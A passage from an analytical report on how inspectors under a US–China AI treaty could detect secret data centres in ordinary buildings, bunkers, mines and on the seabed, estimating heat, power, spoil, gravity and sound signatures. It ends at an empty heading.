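Any building can also look hot from above. Andy Masley, criticising a paper that claimed data centres warm the land around them, argues that satellites record data centres as hot because they are buildings, regardless of what the servers inside are doing. In a search for hidden sites, attributing this heat to servers would produce false alarms. Images taken at night help because the sun is not heating the roof.

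Sharper thermal images also help analysts tell whether a known site is running. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu, a British company, offers thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night, and says a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. At that resolution an analyst can see which chillers are warm. This would be most useful for checking a declared data centre that its owner says is switched off, or a suspicious building already found by other means. It is a slower way to search a whole country, and other buildings, such as bakeries and glassworks, would also be warm at night.

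Wasil and colleagues point out that an owner could pump the heat into a large body of water, so inspectors would need to check the water for warming. Fifteen megawatts would warm a stream flowing at one cubic metre per second by about 3.6°C, which should be easy to measure, but would warm a large river too little to detect.

### The building itself

A building's outline is the least informative visible sign. According to Epoch AI, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips stands a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. About 55 of these cabinets would hold 10,000 H100-equivalents and take up less than 30 square metres, not counting the aisles. Most of a data centre is there to power and cool the chips, so a cheat could house them in a building of almost any shape.

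Construction is easier to see. Epoch AI dates land clearance and new roofs using free but coarse pictures from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, then buys sharper pictures of the sites that interest it. This works well when companies build openly on empty fields. It would fail if the owner converted an existing factory, as SpaceXAI did with the first Colossus, although the building would still need new chillers and transformers beside it.

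### Power use and grid connections

A data centre that is training a model draws a lot of electricity day and night, whereas an office or shop uses much less after hours. Koopmanschap and Barten list other customers with a flat load, including cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters, paper mills and chip factories. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, or about 75 MW each on average. A utility could identify a 10 MW site as a large customer from its records, but could not tell from them whether the site was doing AI work.

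The energy that a training run needs does not depend on how many chips or sites share the work. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1.5 kilowatts per H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ 104 gigawatt-hours,

before cooling. Wasil and colleagues mention that economists have compared China's electricity use with its official growth figures to look for exaggeration, and suggest that a similar comparison could reveal hidden data centres. A single run is far too small for that method at the national level. The United States uses about four million gigawatt-hours a year, so the run would add less than 0.003%. The comparison is more promising for one town or one substation, but it requires local data.

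Local data generally comes from the utility, so this method needs the host's cooperation. A rival could try to steal the records or place its own instruments near power lines, but it might be unable to show others its evidence. Inspectors with legal access could ask every utility for a list of customers with a flat load above 5 MW and compare it with the declared sites. That would be one of the cheapest checks in a treaty and perhaps one of the most valuable.

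Owners can also avoid the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten think that generating power on site makes it fairly easy to hide a data centre from the utility, and that on-site generation may become normal for honest companies too. Wasil and colleagues add that an owner could place a data centre inside a power plant and use electricity before anybody meters it. A data centre with its own power supply would still need cooling, and any gas turbines would need fuel and release hot exhaust, though a power plant would have plenty of fuel and hot exhaust anyway.

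If a site uses the grid, satellite images can show its substation and the lines that lead to it. A request for a new connection may come long before construction starts, so inspectors could get early warning if they had access to the utility's queue of requests.

### Permits and other records

Much of what outsiders know about American data centres comes from paperwork. When satellite pictures alone don't turn up a site, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for text sources, which often give a more precise address. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, which proposes adapting banks' methods against money laundering, suggests linking building permits, requests for grid connections, water use, job advertisements and satellite pictures in one network. A single odd permit means little, but a permit, a large transformer and sudden advertisements for cooling technicians in the same town would be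 worth investigating.

The permit, energy and water databases that the proposal names are American. China publishes much less such data, and any government could tell its officials to leave a secret site out of the records. Permits are therefore useful evidence only if the host cooperates, or at least remains as open as usual. Verification that relied on public records would reveal American sites far more thoroughly than Chinese ones, and the United States would have good reason to object.

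Public records of data centres are incomplete even in the United States, where disclosure rules differ by state and locality (404 Media, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide by November 2025, and it misses many sites under 100 MW. Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites, so the 15% doesn't measure how well a thorough search would do, but it does show that a data centre can go unmapped without being hidden, because nobody has looked for it.

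Records and satellite images work best together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses sites at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and at Memphis to show why announcements and permits alone are not enough. Companies delay or change projects after announcing them, and satellite images provide an independent check on what has been built.

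### The smallest site that others could find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size at which each method stops working. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is less than the 1.5 kilowatts used above for actual H100s but close to the figure for newer chips.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but other states could not rule it out |
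| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Other states could not rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Satellites and power records are unlikely to reveal it |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign outside | No distinctive sign outside |

Other sensors add little to what satellites can show. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, and from an angle, but they still show only the outside of the building, and the host can bar them from its airspace. Intercepting communications is of little use because a training run's heavy traffic stays inside the site, and a cheat could disconnect the training network from the internet. Instruments that detect vibration from fans and compressors must already be near the site, so states can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. These instruments are more useful for underground sites,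 where digging also leaves traces.

The 10 MW threshold comes from an experiment by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who published a program in 2025 that identifies data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total sample size, so the perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret. If the sample included 20 large sites, finding all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 large sites, that upper limit would be about 3%.

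The result for small sites is weaker still, because a program that recognised half of all small data centres would miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis, and that more effort, or an intelligence agency with better pictures, might find smaller sites.

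The results include the number of data centres the program overlooked, but not the number of factories and warehouses it mistook for data centres, which matters most for a search. A program that labelled every large building a data centre would also have found every data centre above 10 MW.

The 10 MW threshold also allows more computing with each generation of chips. At 1.5 kW per chip, 10 MW can power about 6,700 H100s, which would need some 430 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. With the chips used at Colossus 2, the same power provides as much computing as about 11,800 H100s, and the run takes 245 days.

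Satellites would probably notice a 50 MW data centre above ground, so a cheat who needed that much power would have a strong reason to build underground, where the ban would apply. A cheat who needed only 5 MW could use an ordinary building, which the ban would not cover. On the sixfold estimate, work that needs 50 MW today would need 5 MW in about 15 months, so a ban on bunkers would lose much of its relevance to secret projects unless other rules limited algorithmic progress.

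### Why small sites produce false alarms

Analysts looking for a secret data centre have to distinguish it from all the lawful buildings that resemble it. Pilz and Heim, in a 2023 survey cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. The estimate for sites above 10 MW was probably too low even then, because the survey missed some company-owned and Chinese sites, and many more have been built since. Analysts might also confuse other kinds of building with a secret data centre.

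Suppose that a government searches a country with as many commercial buildings as the United States, using a test that wrongly flags 1% of lawful buildings. Suppose also that 5,000 sites of all kinds have cooling equipment on the scale of a 10 MW data centre's. For smaller equipment, Koopmanschap and Barten quote American survey data showing that about 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, as a 1 MW data centre would, and 43% have packaged air conditioning, as a 0.1 MW one might.

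| Size of the secret site | Lawful buildings with similar cooling | False alarms from one test | False alarms from two independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5,000 (assumed) | 50 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 MW | about 177,000 | about 1,800 | about 18 |
| 0.1 MW | about 2.5 million | about 25,000 | about 250 |

The last column assumes that the second test also wrongly flags 1% of lawful buildings and that its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If each test catches a real site 90% of the time, requiring both to flag it would catch it 81% of the time. That small loss is worth accepting for a list that inspectors could work through. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about satellite pictures and power records, since a building that looks normal from above may still use far too much electricity. But a rival would need the host's help to get the power records. Without them,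 it would have to rely on two kinds of satellite picture, and a cheat who had disguised the cooling plant in one would probably have disguised it in the other.

The example's 1% error rate is plausible when the sign is a row of towers beside a small building, but it is optimistic for a 1 MW site, whose chillers look the same as a hotel's. Analysts would have much less evidence there, and would have to accept either more false alarms or more misses.

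Inspectors would have to visit the remaining suspected sites, and states have never allowed many visits. In the 1963 test ban talks, Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. According to War on the Rocks, an American website on defence policy, no technical expert produced these numbers, which were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. At seven visits a year, inspectors could check the 50 false alarms for 10 MW sites in about seven years. If the sixfold rate lasted that long, a single chip could by then do the work of a whole 10 MW site. Checking the 1,800 false alarms for 1 MW sites would take about 250 years.

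## Data centres in bunkers and mines

Companies have openly and legally kept servers in old bunkers and mines for years. A siting ban would not affect most of these sites because they are too small, but the largest has enough power to train a frontier model.

### What exists today

Pionen, probably the most famous data centre in a bunker, lies 30 metres under Stockholm in a civil defence shelter from 1943. Bahnhof, a Swedish internet company, opened it as a data centre in 2008 (Alger 2012, *The Art of the Data Center*). Data Center Map's *Bahnhof* lists Pionen's full capacity as 0.8 MW, enough for about 530 H100s. Bahnhof is now converting a second wartime shelter, in Gothenburg, which has a hall of about 6,000 square metres (Oladimeji 2025). Other companies keep servers in former military bunkers in the Swiss Alps and in Kent, England. Most of these projects reuse existing caves, mines and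 shelters (Miller 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*).

Iron Mountain, an American records company, rents out about 31,000 square metres of data centre space in an old limestone mine in Pennsylvania, according to Semafor. At 2,000 square metres per 10,000 H100-equivalents, that space could hold about 155,000 H100-equivalents. But underground sites usually run out of power and cooling before they run out of floor space.

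The Lefdal data centre occupies a former olivine mine on the west coast of Norway. 3i Infrastructure, which agreed in March 2026 to buy a majority stake, said the site had 37 MW of operating capacity and another 43 MW under construction, and used only one of the mine's six levels. According to BeBeez, a financial news site, most of the mine's 75 halls are still empty and its capacity could eventually reach 200 MW. The data centre's liquid cooling can handle cabinets that draw 300 kilowatts each, more than twice what Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets draw.

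China has at least one large tunnel site. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, built a data centre in the hills of Guizhou province that can hold 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them in five tunnels, according to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). If each of those 50,000 servers drew 400 watts, the tunnels would use about 20 MW. Tencent replanted the slopes, it says to protect the local environment, and from a distance the site looks like a natural hillside. The company has publicised the site widely.

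The next table compares these sites with large ones on the surface. The power figures for the surface sites come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). The last column assumes that H100s fill each site, and that each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Site | Power | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
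|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | 0.8 MW | 15 years |
| Lefdal, operating in March 2026 | 37 MW | 117 days |
| Lefdal, with the part under construction | 80 MW | 54 days |
| Lefdal, possible final size | 200 MW | 22 days |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia (surface) | 221 MW | 20 days |
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle (surface) | 1,037 MW | 4 days |

Lefdal's capacity serves many customers, so no single customer could use all of it for training. Still, an ordinary commercial company has a data centre inside a mountain with enough power to repeat a recent frontier training run in under two months.

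### The attacks in the Gulf

Owners used to put data centres underground mainly for cool air and for protection against theft and disaster. They gained a stronger reason in March 2026, when Iranian missile and drone attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was attacking Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

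In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. They published a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Iran had evidently found the site even though its location was not public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

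Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the Emirates were quietly revising the plan and would probably build a network of sites across the country instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials were considering putting some sites underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design would also include drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, backup power and cooling, and probably blast-resistant concrete. The first phase, of 1 gigawatt, would go ahead with some added protection.

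Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. The plan still matters for theories of deterrence. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, the numerical model of strikes on compute, assumes that companies will go on concentrating chips in a few very large sites, but damage to two data centres was enough to make Emirati officials consider spreading them out.

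The American military is interested in buried computing too. Traysar, which develops underground infrastructure for the military, has built a truck-mounted drilling rig. It is working with Armada, which makes transportable data centres, to put AI computing underground. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) reports that the two companies want to link many such sites so that critical work does not depend on any single site. Armada's largest module is rated at 10 MW and its second largest at 1.77 MW. Even the smaller one would hold nearly 1,200 H100s, above a treaty limit of 1,000.

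For now the two companies plan only to explore the idea. A much larger American project would be above ground. In November 2026 the US Army offered land at nine bases for commercial data centres with their own power plants, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). Those sites would be easy to see but hard to inspect, because foreign inspectors would have to enter an army base.

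### What a siting ban would cost an exposed state

The Emirates could keep much of the new plan under a siting ban. They could spread out their sites, install interceptors and put concrete walls around transformers. But they would have to give up the halls inside mountains, the part of the plan that would best protect the military's data.

Copying data to another country is a cheaper form of protection, which Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, recommends in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). This works well for bank records but helps less when a government needs AI during a war, because the copy is useful only if there are chips abroad to run it on, a working connection to them and a host willing to help.

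The drafters could reduce this drawback by choosing a suitable depth limit. If the ban applied only to sites with more than five metres of cover, an owner could bury a data hall under four metres of soil and concrete. That would stop an attack drone's small warhead, but not a great power's heaviest bombs. A Gulf state would be protected against most of what Iran fired in March, while the United States could still reach the site if it had to. Iran's larger ballistic missiles would remain a threat. Nobody has tested such a compromise in negotiations.

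A treaty between the United States and China alone would not bind the Emirates, but it could still affect them, because American companies supply the chips and will use many of them. If the treaty banned its parties from using buried clusters anywhere, OpenAI could not train a model inside an Emirati mountain. Washington also has leverage, since it has already persuaded the Emirates to cut AI ties with China in exchange for American chips. But the Emirates would be giving up a defence against Iran to reassure Beijing, and would probably want something in return, such as American air defences or a promise of help after an attack.

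### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, and rock is a poor place to put it. Water is much better. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,190 joules, so to carry away 150 MW with water that warms by 10°C, the owner needs a flow of

150,000,000 ÷ (4,190 × 10) ≈ 3,600 kilograms, or 3.6 cubic metres, a second.

At 2 metres a second, that flow fills a pipe 1.5 metres across, and a second pipe has to carry the warm water out. An owner without a river or the sea nearby can evaporate water instead. Each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 million joules, so removing 150 MW of heat would take about 62 kilograms a second, or 5,400 tonnes a day. Air cooling needs by far the largest openings. The last column below assumes that the air warms by 15°C and leaves at 10 metres a second.

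| Heat | Water warmed by 10°C | Water evaporated | Size of the air outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | 3.6 m³ a second | 5,400 tonnes a day | 830 m² |
| 15 MW | 0.36 m³ a second | 540 tonnes a day | 83 m² |
| 1.5 MW | 0.036 m³ a second | 54 tonnes a day | 8 m² |

The air outlet for a 150 MW data centre would be nearly 30 metres on each side, with an intake of similar size, and analysts could hardly miss it. The outlet for a 1.5 MW data centre would be no bigger than a garage door.

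The rock around a bunker or mine could not absorb a data centre's heat for long. A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s releases about 104 gigawatt-hours of heat, excluding the energy used for cooling. Warming a cubic metre of granite by 20°C takes about 43 million joules, so that heat would warm 8.7 million cubic metres by 20°C. The run would take 100,000 H100s 29 days, and in that time heat travels only about two metres into rock, so the tunnels would need more than four square kilometres of wall. A slower run would need less wall because the heat has longer to spread, but even a 290-day run would need well over a square kilometre.

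A buried data centre has to release its heat outdoors at a fixed location. The Lefdal mine data centre uses the fjord beside it. According to BeBeez, cold fjord water cools a separate freshwater circuit through 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, 90 MW in all. To remove 80 MW of heat, the site would need about 1.9 cubic metres of fjord water a second if the water warmed by 10°C. Satellite images would show little of this, because the heat exchangers are inside the mine and the ends of the pipes can be under water.

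The pipes would still be a weak point. If an attacker broke them, a tank with 1,000 cubic metres of chilled water would absorb 150 MW for less than five minutes, after which the owner would have to shut the chips down. The owner could add more pipes at different points on the shore and repair the broken ones within days or weeks. An attacker who wanted to stop the work for months would have to strike repeatedly, and the chips would survive. In the simple model of when a strike is worthwhile, hitting only the cooling gives the attacker a short delay at much the same risk of war.

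Electricity is another weak point, though owners can move much of the equipment indoors. When Lefdal added a connection to the regional 132-kilovolt grid, raising its supply from 20 to 80 MW, it put the new transformers in separate halls deep in the mountain to keep out people and drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. A treaty that allowed underground chips only if the transformers stood in the open would ban this design. Power lines must still cross open ground unless the owner generates electricity inside, and then the engines or turbines need air and an exhaust.

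### Can a frontier site go underground?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier AI needs data centres "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground" to escape conventional attack. This is true of the very largest sites. Cooling New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would take about 25 cubic metres of water a second, the flow of a fair-sized river, if the water warmed by the same 10°C. Even at its possible final size, Lefdal would be only a fifth as large as New Carlisle is now.

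Building underground also takes longer. Larry Hall, whose Kansas company Survival Condo sells bunkers, told Jones that an underground data centre would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three on the surface. A delay of 18 months is long in this industry, because the record for the largest site has been doubling every seven months and at that rate grows about sixfold in 18. Hendrycks and Khoja make the related argument that a state that spent heavily on protection would fall behind in the race.

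Reusing an old mine is faster. Lefdal's owners announced the project in 2015 and opened it in 2017, with far less power than it has now.

Money is a smaller obstacle for a government. Hall puts the price of a new American bunker at more than $2,000 per square foot, twice that of a surface building. At that price, the 2,000 square metres needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $43 million, $21 million more than on the surface. The chips, at about $31,000 each, would cost over $300 million. Hall's figure leaves out power and cooling, which also cost more underground, and he has an interest in making bunkers sound affordable. In early 2025 the bunker builders who spoke to Semafor could not point to a completed data centre. But even if the true extra cost were three times as high, it would be about a fifth of the price of the chips.

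Whether the claim holds therefore depends on the state's aim. A state racing to build the world's largest cluster would lose time by putting it under a mountain. But if an agreement had stopped everyone else's frontier training, there would be no race, and a site of 37 or 80 MW would be large enough to break the agreement. Better algorithms reduce the size needed every year. Hendrycks and Khoja are describing today's competition, and their argument is weakest under a treaty.

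The phrase "conventional attacks" also covers a wide range of weapons. The thirty metres of rock above Pionen, in Sweden, would protect its servers from any drone. American bombs reached Fordow through far more rock than that, although nobody has been able to assess the damage fully. A state that chose a mine for protection against a great power would need a very deep one. Few mines are both that deep and near a large supply of water and electricity, so there are fewer places worth watching.

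### Finding a tunnel

Digging produces broken rock, called spoil. Suppose a state dug a hall of 2,000 square metres, 6 metres high, for 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that access tunnels and plant rooms doubled the volume. It would remove 24,000 cubic metres of solid rock, which swells by about half when broken. The resulting 36,000 cubic metres would fill 1,800 large lorries, or form a heap 5 metres deep covering most of a football pitch. A site ten times larger would leave a heap of the same depth covering about seven hectares. Satellites can detect new heaps of this size and the associated road and traffic, and radar satellites can do so at night and through cloud.

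Some satellites can also measure ground movements of a few millimetres by comparing radar images taken at different times. If the volume of sinking above the hall were 1% of the volume dug out, spread over an area 200 metres square, the ground would fall by about 6 millimetres. Sinking of this size is plausible in soft ground, and the method could detect it. Tunnels in hard rock such as granite cause much less sinking, and a state that wanted protection would prefer hard rock.

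Seismic instruments can pick up blasting and drilling, and later the vibration of pumps. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that only Scher and Thiergart's included this kind of geophysical sensing. They did not estimate how small a site the sensing could find, because an owner can suppress the signals.

Gravity sensing depends on the missing mass of the rock. A 12,000-cubic-metre hall in granite lacks about 32,000 tonnes. If its centre were 50 metres down, gravity directly above would be weaker by about

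(6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ÷ 50² ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ m/s²,

or one part in 11 million. A good portable instrument can detect a difference more than ten times smaller. Instruments on aircraft are about ten times too coarse, and those on satellites are far worse. So gravity sensing could help inspectors who already stood on the hillside and wanted to know whether the owner had left a hall off the plans. It could not help a rival search a country from outside.

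All these methods work best during excavation, but most underground data centres occupy spaces that others dug long ago. The spoil heaps at a disused mine may be a century old. Teague and colleagues point out that an owner could pass off new construction as mining or civil engineering. They add that underground sites are much easier to maintain than seabed sites, but may also be easier to detect once built.

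Underground sites can be hard to find even when the searcher knows where to look. South Korea, for example, has found four North Korean tunnels under the border zone since 1974. Soldiers found the first when they noticed vapour rising from the ground, and a defector's information led to the third.

A rival that found a tunnel would still have to work out what was in it. Satellite pictures showed construction at Fordow years before other intelligence established its purpose. Underground data centres are no easier to recognise from outside. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of surface sites such as Ulanqab largely from their cooling equipment, but at Lefdal the heat exchangers and the new transformers are inside the mountain, so an analyst would have little to count. The power line gives a useful upper limit on what the site can draw from the grid, but other underground works have large power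 lines too. Some hydroelectric stations are in caverns, with thick cables and large flows of water, and deep gold mines need refrigeration plants of many megawatts to keep the miners alive.

States could narrow the search for hidden data centres by comparing what goes into a site with what comes out. A mine that uses 15 MW sends out ore and a hydroelectric station sends out power, whereas a data centre takes in electricity all day and sends out only heat and data. An underground site that steadily draws a lot of power but has almost no lorry traffic would therefore deserve an inspection. This method would fail at a working mine that also housed servers, and ServerNews reports that a data centre has already opened in such a mine in the Dolomites.

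## Data centres on the seabed and aboard submarines

Cooling is the main difficulty for a data centre in a mine, but it is easy under the sea, where the water also hides the site from satellites. A siting ban would have to deal with two very different kinds of undersea site. Companies have already built underwater data centres, which are sealed vessels fixed on the seabed with a cable to shore for power and data. Servers aboard a submarine would take power from its reactor and have no cable, but AI training aboard a submarine is hypothetical.

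### Underwater data centres today

| Site | Depth | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Project Natick, California, 2015 | 11 m | one cabinet of servers |
| Microsoft's Project Natick, Orkney, 2018–2020 | 36 m | 0.24 MW |
| Highlander, Hainan | 35 m | not published |
| Highlander, Shanghai | about 10 m | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned |

In Microsoft's trial off Orkney, in Scotland, only six of the 855 servers under water failed in just over two years, against eight of 135 in a comparison group on land, according to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. Microsoft thinks the main reasons for the lower failure rate were the dry nitrogen inside the vessel and the absence of people bumping into things. But none of the servers contained the kind of chip that trains AI models, and Microsoft has since ended the project.

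Highlander, a Chinese company, runs the only commercial underwater data centres. Off Hainan it has two vessels with about 400 servers each, and its long-term target is 100 vessels. Its newer site is 10 km off Shanghai, next to a wind farm that supplies most of its power. According to Zhang (2026), in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*, the site is planned to total 24 MW over two phases, but only the first, of 2.3 MW, is running. Construction of the second had not begun in June, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). Some news reports, including Canakci (2026), *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China*, give the planned total as the site's capacity.

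At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 2.3 MW would run about 1,500 H100s, which would take five years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. With 24 MW, the same run would take six months. HiCloud, the Highlander subsidiary that operates the sites, says it will eventually build a 500 MW site. Alex Cordovil, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, told Fierce Network (*China's HiCloud goes under the sea with new data center*) that such projects look more like proofs of concept, or even a marketing gimmick.

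### A cluster of 100,000 chips under water

In a September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could secretly train a frontier model on an undersea cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW. At an assumed 2 MW per vessel, that means 75 to 100 vessels, spaced 15 to 30 metres apart over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. It would take more than 600 vessels like Natick's.

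Power is not a serious problem, because submarine cables already carry a gigawatt or more. Cooling is easier than on land. Natick pumped sea water through heat exchangers behind the servers, and cooling took only 3% of the site's power. Other designs immerse the servers in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity and passes their heat out through the vessel's wall.

Networking is harder. A typical design for 8,192 chips has 256 switches connected to the servers and another 36 linking those switches together. At the same ratio, 100,000 chips would need about 3,100 of the first kind and 440 of the second, and thousands of the links among them would have to run between vessels. A field of 9 hectares is 300 metres across, too far for ordinary optical links, so the owner would need more expensive long-range ones. Teague and colleagues think a determined state could solve this by spending more.

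They regard repairs as the main obstacle. Technicians at a large cluster regularly clean the ends of fibres and unplug and reseat optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light. Nobody can do this inside a sealed vessel. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster six times as large would be interrupted about twice an hour.

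### How much repairs matter

Many failures do not need a technician. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with larger clusters, where a failure occurs about every 18 minutes. In a run on about 32,000 chips, hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, but switches and network cables caused only 5%. Software often identified the faulty server and removed it from the job. The team also let the rest of the cluster keep training while one group of chips restarted, which raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

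Networks can also be built to route around broken links. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a network that OpenAI used to train its latest frontier models. It reports that many network failures occurred during training, but very few stopped a job or slowed it much.

We can roughly calculate how many servers a cluster would lose if nobody could repair it. One failure every 18 minutes is 80 a day. If each server holds eight chips, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers, and 0.64% of the servers fail each day. The table gives how long a run of 10²⁶ operations would take, assuming that the remaining servers keep working and ignoring time lost to restarts.

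| | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians repair every failure | 29 days | 290 days |
| One failure in five disables a server for good | 30 days | about a year |
| Every failure disables a server for good | 32 days | never finishes |

In the worst case, the smaller cluster's servers would fail so quickly that it would complete only about half the run. The larger one would finish with a fifth of its servers dead, which the owner could offset by installing spares. The need for repairs therefore seems a less decisive obstacle for a very large cluster than Teague and colleagues suggest, and a greater one for a small cluster that trains slowly.

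The calculation could be wrong in either direction. One broken switch can cut off many healthy servers. On the other hand, Natick's servers failed about an eighth as often as servers on land, although Teague and colleagues point out that nitrogen does not protect optical links.

The owner of a seabed cluster could also lift a vessel out of the water to repair it. Microsoft needed a full day to recover its Natick vessel, using a special barge in unusually calm seas. Subsea Cloud, an American company that has announced underwater data centres, claims its lighter design can be recovered in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale. Highlander made maintenance cheaper at Shanghai by putting the power equipment on a steel platform above the water, where it is visible to satellites.

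### Detecting heat

All the electricity that enters an underwater data centre warms the sea. How much the surface warms depends on how fast the current carries the heat away and how deep it mixes. Teague and colleagues calculate the effect of 200 MW on a current of 0.17 metres a second, crossing a site 100 metres wide and mixing to a depth of 10 metres. A cubic metre of sea water takes about 4 million joules to warm by 1°C, so the rise is

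200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3°C.

Sea surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins, and most coastal currents are faster than 0.17 metres a second. Teague and colleagues conclude that satellites would probably miss the site in open coastal water. Satellites would have a better chance of detecting it in a sheltered inlet or a lake, where 150 MW might warm the surface by 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes.

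Satellites have tracked the warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant had a capacity of 5,900 MW and released its heat at the surface. SatVu's thermal images are sharper, but its sensor works at wavelengths poorly suited to measuring the sea's temperature.

The comparison with natural variation may be a little too pessimistic. An analyst could compare one patch of sea with the water beside it and average many images, because a data centre stays in place while eddies come and go. This might reveal a persistent difference smaller than 0.3°C, but would hardly help to detect a 15 MW site, which would warm the same current by about 0.02°C.

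Highlander's Shanghai site gives an idea of the effect at small scale. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc thử nghiệm trung tâm dữ liệu dưới biển*, its environmental assessment allows for a discharge of 150 litres of water a second, about 5°C warmer than the intake, which carries roughly 3 MW of heat. HiCloud says that a trial at sea found less than 1°C of warming within two metres of the heat exchanger.

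### Detecting sound

An underwater data centre hums because its transformers vibrate at twice the mains frequency, that is, at 100 or 120 hertz depending on the country. Teague and colleagues put the combined sound of the 75 to 100 vessels at 127 to 147 decibels one metre away, on the scale for underwater sound. A single offshore wind turbine is louder, at about 156 decibels.

They estimate that an instrument could detect the hum above background noise at about 75 decibels. In shallow water, sound loses roughly 15 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold, so a source of 127 decibels fades to 75 at about 3 km and one of 147 at about 60 km. Real coastal water absorbs more sound over long distances, and they use a working range of 5 to 20 km. A site with a tenth of the power would be 10 decibels quieter, so by the same formula an instrument would have to be within about 1 to 4 km to detect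 it.

The US Navy's deep-sea microphones can detect very faint sources hundreds of kilometres away, but they depend on a layer of water, 600 to 1,200 metres down, that carries sound over long distances. A data centre in 35 metres of coastal water is outside that layer. A rival would need its own sensors nearby, such as sonobuoys, which are floating microphones that ships or aircraft can drop. A sonobuoy lasts about eight hours, which is long enough to record a machine that runs continuously, and a rival could use two of them to locate the source.

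Ships, oil platforms, pumping stations and wind farms produce sound at the same frequencies, so the hum alone would not identify its source. A source that never moved, in a place where the host had declared nothing, would deserve a closer look. An underwater drone could then image the seabed with sonar, covering 9 hectares in only a few passes. But sonar is noisy, so a host watching for intruders would probably notice the drone.

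### Watching shipyards and cable ships

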